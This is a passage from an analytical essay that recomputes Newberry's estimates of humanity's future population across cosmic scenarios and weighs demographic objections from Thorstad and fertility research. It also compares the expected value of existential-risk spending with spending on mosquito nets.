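People could also destroy themselves much sooner. The forecasts he cites for the chance of extinction this century range from 1% to about 20%. He kept the million years anyway, because early extinction can take at most a million years off the average, while a civilisation that made itself safe might last until Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. A one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting that long adds a million years to the average. The arithmetic is correct, but the million-year figure, which he took from the fossil record, therefore depends on a guess about how safe people can become.

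For the Solar System, Newberry noted that the Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, and multiplied an Earth population of 10 billion by that factor to get 2 × 10¹⁹ people. This figure is cautious because it allows each person 17 megawatts of sunlight, the same as on Earth at that population. He assumed that the civilisation would last between a million and 5 billion years, with every length in that range equally likely, giving an average of 2.5 billion years.

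The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and few new ones will form after about 10 trillion years. That gives an average duration of 5 trillion years. Newberry halved it to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes state and destroys everything in its path. For the reachable universe, he kept the same duration and varied the number of galaxies from about 80, the number in our Local Group, to the 20 billion that Ord counted.

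Newberry assumed that digital persons would use 1% of the available starlight and that each would need 20 watts, the power of a human brain. As evidence that they are possible, he cited a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected, which makes capable machines more likely but doesn't settle whether they would be persons. Because of that uncertainty, he rated digital persons as less likely than general AI.

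### Recomputing the totals

The last column of this table uses the inputs that Newberry describes in his text, multiplied out again.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Newberry's total | Recomputed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital | 10⁴ | 8.7 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Solar System | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
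| Solar System, digital | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Milky Way, digital | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Reachable universe | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Reachable universe, digital | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ | 5 × 10⁵⁴ |

The largest error is in the Milky Way scenario. Newberry multiplied 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star by 10¹¹ stars and wrote 10²⁵, but the product is 2 × 10³⁰. This shortfall of about five orders of magnitude carries over into the estimate for the reachable universe.

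Several smaller errors partly cancel out. The report gives the duration for the two largest scenarios as 1, 2.5, 10 and 50 trillion years in different places. It uses 4 billion galaxies in one place and 8 billion in another, although the average of 80 and 20 billion is 10 billion. For digital persons on Earth, it gives a figure of 20 watts each but then divides by 12.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the calculation wrongly assumes that every star gives off the Sun's full output for 2.5 trillion years. A star like the Sun shines for only about 10 billion years, and stars that last for trillions of years are far dimmer. If starlight is the only source of power, the totals for the Milky Way and the reachable universe are about 250 times too high. Feeding matter into black holes might supply the difference.

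The example of a sceptical reader also goes wrong. This reader gives one chance in 10,000 to people filling the Solar System and no chance to anything larger, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons. Newberry links to an online simulation in which readers can enter their own probabilities, and for these inputs he reports 10²⁸ lives. Multiplying them gives

10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷ = 10²³

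Digital persons add only a thousandth to that, even though this reader supposes they use a billion times fewer resources than people with bodies. A total of 10²⁸ lives would be ten times what someone certain that civilisation will fill the Solar System should expect.

The billionfold advantage probably comes from the Milky Way error, because his figures imply that ratio only in the Milky Way and reachable-universe rows. In the other rows, and in all the recomputed ones, the ratio is about 10,000.

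Newberry's headline figure of 10³⁰ expected lives has the opposite fault of being too small for his own table. A one-in-a-million chance that people with bodies fill the Milky Way would contribute 10³⁰ expected lives on his figures, or 5 × 10³⁴ on the recomputed ones. For the expected number to be 10³⁰, the chance that digital persons fill the reachable universe would have to be below about 1 in 10²⁴. Yet he argues at length that dismissing these scenarios would be overconfident.

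Newberry's qualitative conclusions still hold. Each move outwards from Earth multiplies the total by at least 10 billion, and the sceptic still expects a billion times as many lives as in the Earth scenario. The Earth total of about 10¹⁴ is correct given its assumptions, although these include a constant population of 11 billion for a million years.

### Why the mean follows the largest scenario

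Suppose that someone assigns the following probabilities to four futures:

| Future | Total lives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| People die out within a few centuries | 10¹¹ | 60% |
| A million years on Earth | 10¹⁴ | 30% |
| People fill the Solar System | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9.9% |
| Digital persons fill the reachable universe | 5 × 10⁵⁴ | 0.1% |

The mean is 0.001 × 5 × 10⁵⁴ = 5 × 10⁵¹, and the other three rows change it by less than one part in 10²⁵. The median is 10¹¹, meaning that the future is as likely to hold more lives than this as fewer.

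Cutting the last probability to one in a million lowers the mean a thousandfold but does not change the median. Changing the first two probabilities to 45% each raises the median a thousandfold to 10¹⁴, with no effect on the mean. The mean therefore depends almost entirely on the probability people know least about, while the median depends on the chance of surviving the next few centuries. The mean is also far from any total that could occur. In this example, there is a 99.9% chance that the true number is at least 10²⁵ times smaller than the mean.

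Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the purpose. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They reuse six of Newberry's rows and say that the mean is the relevant figure, which is correct for somebody trying to bring about as many good lives as possible on average. They point out that a 50% chance of no future lives only halves the mean, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the Earth estimate by 100. The median is more useful for anyone who wants to know how many people are likely to live.

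When Greaves and MacAskill average two published estimates of the risk from pandemics, they take the geometric mean, which averages the exponents, because the higher estimate would set the order of magnitude of the ordinary mean. For the four futures above, the geometric mean is about 3 × 10¹³ lives. This is a reasonable compromise between experts who disagree, but it is not the expected number of lives.

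The gap between the median and the mean is even wider in the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and Newberry discusses. If everyone who will ever live is ranked by date of birth, a person with no other evidence has a 90% chance of not being in the first tenth. About 120 billion people have been born so far, which gives a 90% chance that the final total will be below 1.2 trillion. More generally, the chance that the total exceeds k times the number born so far is 1/k. The median is at k = 2, with another 120 billion lives to come. The mean is infinite because the probabilities of larger totals do not shrink fast enough to keep it finite.

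Newberry uses the infinite mean to argue that the Doomsday Argument does not make the expected future small. He also doubts the argument itself. On one view of such reasoning, a person is more likely to exist if more people live in total, and this exactly cancels the argument's shift towards a smaller total. If the argument did work, the median number of future lives would be about the number lived so far, but the mean would be infinite.

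### Whether people would fill the space

Multiplying capacity by time assumes that the population is at capacity. David Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the technical question of how many people a place could support is separate from the demographic question of how many will live there. He writes that population rose with the food supply for most of history, but that people in industrial societies have fewer children than they could feed, partly because of changing customs and weaker religion.

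He also objects to the durations. If the chance of extinction in each century is a constant r, the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is constant at 20% a century, humanity survives for an average of 4 more centuries. At 1% the average is 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is 999. With 10 billion people on Earth, the expected number of future lives is then 4 × 10¹⁰, 10¹² or 10¹³, all below Newberry's 10¹⁴. For humanity to last an average of 2.5 billion years in the Solar System, the risk would have to be about 1 in 25 million per century. Extinction risk also limits how far people can spread, because light takes about 1,000 centuries to cross the Milky Way, and at 1% a century the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 23,000.

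This objection is weaker if we average over uncertainty about r. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 20% and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected duration is then 104 centuries, compared with 4 if r were certain to be 20%. Here too, the most favourable possibility accounts for nearly all of the average, even though it is unlikely.

The demographic objection relies on evidence of falling fertility, and its main source is *Depopulation and longtermism*, by the University of Texas economists Geruso and Spears (2025). They calculate that if world fertility settled at the level of the United States today, or of Europe or Latin America, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, which means that four-fifths of all humans would already have been born. Births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million a year by 2350.

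A simple calculation comes close to their result. Let b be the number of births in one generation, F the average number of children per woman, and R the number needed for each generation to replace itself, about 2.1. Each generation is then F/R times the size of the last, and adding up all future generations gives

future lives = b ÷ (1 − F/R)

At 140 million births a year and 30 years to a generation, b is 4.2 billion.

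| Children per woman | Future lives |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 billion |
| 1.3 | 11 billion |
| 1.66 | 20 billion |
| 1.8 | 29 billion |
| 2.0 | 88 billion |
| 2.1 or more | no limit from fertility |

The carrying capacity does not appear in the formula, so an Earth that could feed 200 billion people would have no more future lives than one that could feed 12 billion, as long as fertility stayed at 1.66 children per woman.

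The evidence that fertility is falling has grown since Newberry wrote. The United Nations (2024) expected world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Women were having 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had probably fallen below replacement for the first time. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a model of 236 countries since 1950 that separates a worldwide trend from each country's own. The national trend is pushing fertility down in 219 countries and levelling off in none. The model projects that world population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

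### Replies to Thorstad

One reply is that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population until average fertility rises again. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling fast even in those groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size, and that the change would take many centuries. Another reply is that technology will make raising children easier. He answers that fertility fell despite washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours.

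His answers are convincing about the next few centuries but much less so about the next million years. At 1.66 children per woman, 10 billion people would die out in about 3,000 years, so any scenario that lasts a million years already assumes that fertility recovers. The recovery could be small. If 100 million survivors went on having 2.2 children per woman instead of 2.1, and could build homes in space, their descendants would reach the Solar System figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ people in about 17,000 years. That is enough time for a small minority with a lasting preference for large families to become the majority, and for customs to change again, so demographic evidence from the past century is of little use either way.

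*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) finds that if fertility recovers only to replacement, the population's long-run size would depend on when the recovery began. At 1.66 children per woman, the population more than halves every century, so delaying the recovery by a century would make every later generation less than half as large. A population that settled at 1 billion and lasted a million years would include 10¹³ lives, about a tenth of Newberry's Earth total. A permanent decline would leave only 20 billion, about one five-thousandth of Newberry's total.

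Whether anything would push numbers back up to capacity depends on the theory of fertility. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare three, asking what would happen if a catastrophe killed half of all people:

- If custom decides how many children people have, numbers stay half as large as they would have been.
- If natural resources limit numbers, the survivors have more land and food each, raise more children, and fill the space again.
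- If parents weigh children against their own consumption and time, fewer workers mean higher wages, which make time spent on children more expensive. A large enough loss can then grow instead of healing.

Only the resource theory predicts that the population will return to capacity, and economists generally think it does not describe modern societies. Alexandrie and Eden say it might apply again, either because natural selection favours people who want more children, or because machine labour and capital multiply until they run short of energy or land.

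The objection is weakest for digital persons. Thorstad notes that a digital population programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to approach its maximum size. Digital persons account for most of the expected number of lives, so his objection mainly affects the scenarios that contribute least to it. He treats this as a reason for longtermists to care more about digital minds, and leaves readers to judge whether that conclusion is acceptable.

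Even settlers who wanted to expand might do so slowly. Thorstad takes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and adds a pause of a thousand years at each star while the settlement fills up. With stars about five light years apart, this slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The number of stars reached grows as the cube of the distance travelled, so at any given date the settlers have reached 8,000 times fewer stars than in Tarsney's model.

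If s is the speed of expansion and r is now the yearly risk of extinction, the expected value of settlement in this model is roughly proportional to s³ ÷ r⁴. If s falls by a factor of 20, r must therefore fall by a factor of 20^(3/4), or about 9.5, to keep the expected value the same. Thorstad's results are consistent with this. In Tarsney's model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health only if the risk is below 1.34% a century. Adding the pauses lowers this threshold to 0.145%, a fall by a factor of about 9.2.

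A slow population decline could also make the larger scenarios less likely. Geruso and Spears argue that a shrinking population may not sustain the past century's growth in living standards, and that a few hundred million people would be more vulnerable to disasters that a larger population could survive. If so, low fertility over the next 300 years could reduce the chance of ever leaving Earth, even if birth rates later recover. This seems the most useful form of the demographic objection, because it concerns centuries for which demographers have some evidence.

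### Scenarios against a single number

KC (2026), in *Humanity after the peak*, extends population projections under four standard climate-research scenarios to 2300. In the middle scenario, world population declines to about 4.2 billion. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives the full range, from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. In 2100, the highest projection is only 1.6 times the lowest, so a single projection omits much less variation for 2100 than for 2300.

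These scenarios have no probabilities attached. The statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková assigned probabilities to future population sizes in 2023, and Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* reports a median of 7.5 billion for 2300. Probabilities are more useful to planners than scenarios, since a sea wall, for example, has to be designed to protect a particular number of people. Records from about 200 countries over 70 years support the probabilities, at least for this century. The probabilities for 2300 are much less reliable, because they assume that the future will vary in the ways the past did.

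Nobody has such records for the settlement of galaxies, so any odds given for it are opinions, and the answer depends on them. This is true even when an author claims no particular knowledge. Newberry treated every number of galaxies from 80 to 20 billion as equally likely, which sounds neutral but has no evidence behind it and implies a 99% chance of reaching more than 200 million. Treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, which has no evidence behind it either, would lower the mean from 10 billion galaxies to 1 billion and the median from 10 billion to about 1.3 million.

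A list of scenarios can also hide how little is known by omitting possibilities. None of Newberry's scenarios has a population below 10 billion, although most demographers now expect decline over the coming centuries. Readers may assume that the truth lies between the first and last rows, or that a middle row is the most likely, although its position doesn't make it so.

These faults are worse in a single number. Newberry's 10³⁰ depends on all his guesses, and readers can't tell from the figure alone that it disagrees with his table, where 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplied by 10¹¹ gives 2 × 10³⁰. The table also lets readers reject one assumption and keep the rest, as Thorstad does.

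The strongest evidence for using a range comes from how the estimates are used in decisions. Greaves and MacAskill tested their argument with three estimates of the number of future lives: a main estimate of 10²⁴, which they think any reasonable estimate would exceed, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which is Newberry's Earth scenario. They then estimated how many lives $100 would add through several kinds of work to prevent catastrophe, compared with about 0.025 lives saved by spending it on mosquito nets.

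| Spending $100 on | 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The estimates of how much the spending would reduce each risk are partly guesses, especially for AI. On the table's figures, detecting asteroids beats mosquito nets only if the expected number of future lives is above about 8 × 10¹⁶, and preventing pandemics does so only if it is above about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. If those inputs are accepted, the ranking is the same at 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁴ future lives, so there is no need to choose between them.

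If only 25 billion people are still to be born, $100 spent on AI safety adds 0.025 lives, the same number that $100 spent on mosquito nets saves. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, permanent low fertility would therefore remove the advantage of all three kinds of work over mosquito nets. A small chance of a much larger future population would restore it, and judging that chance would require separate evidence about fertility recovery, space settlement and digital minds.
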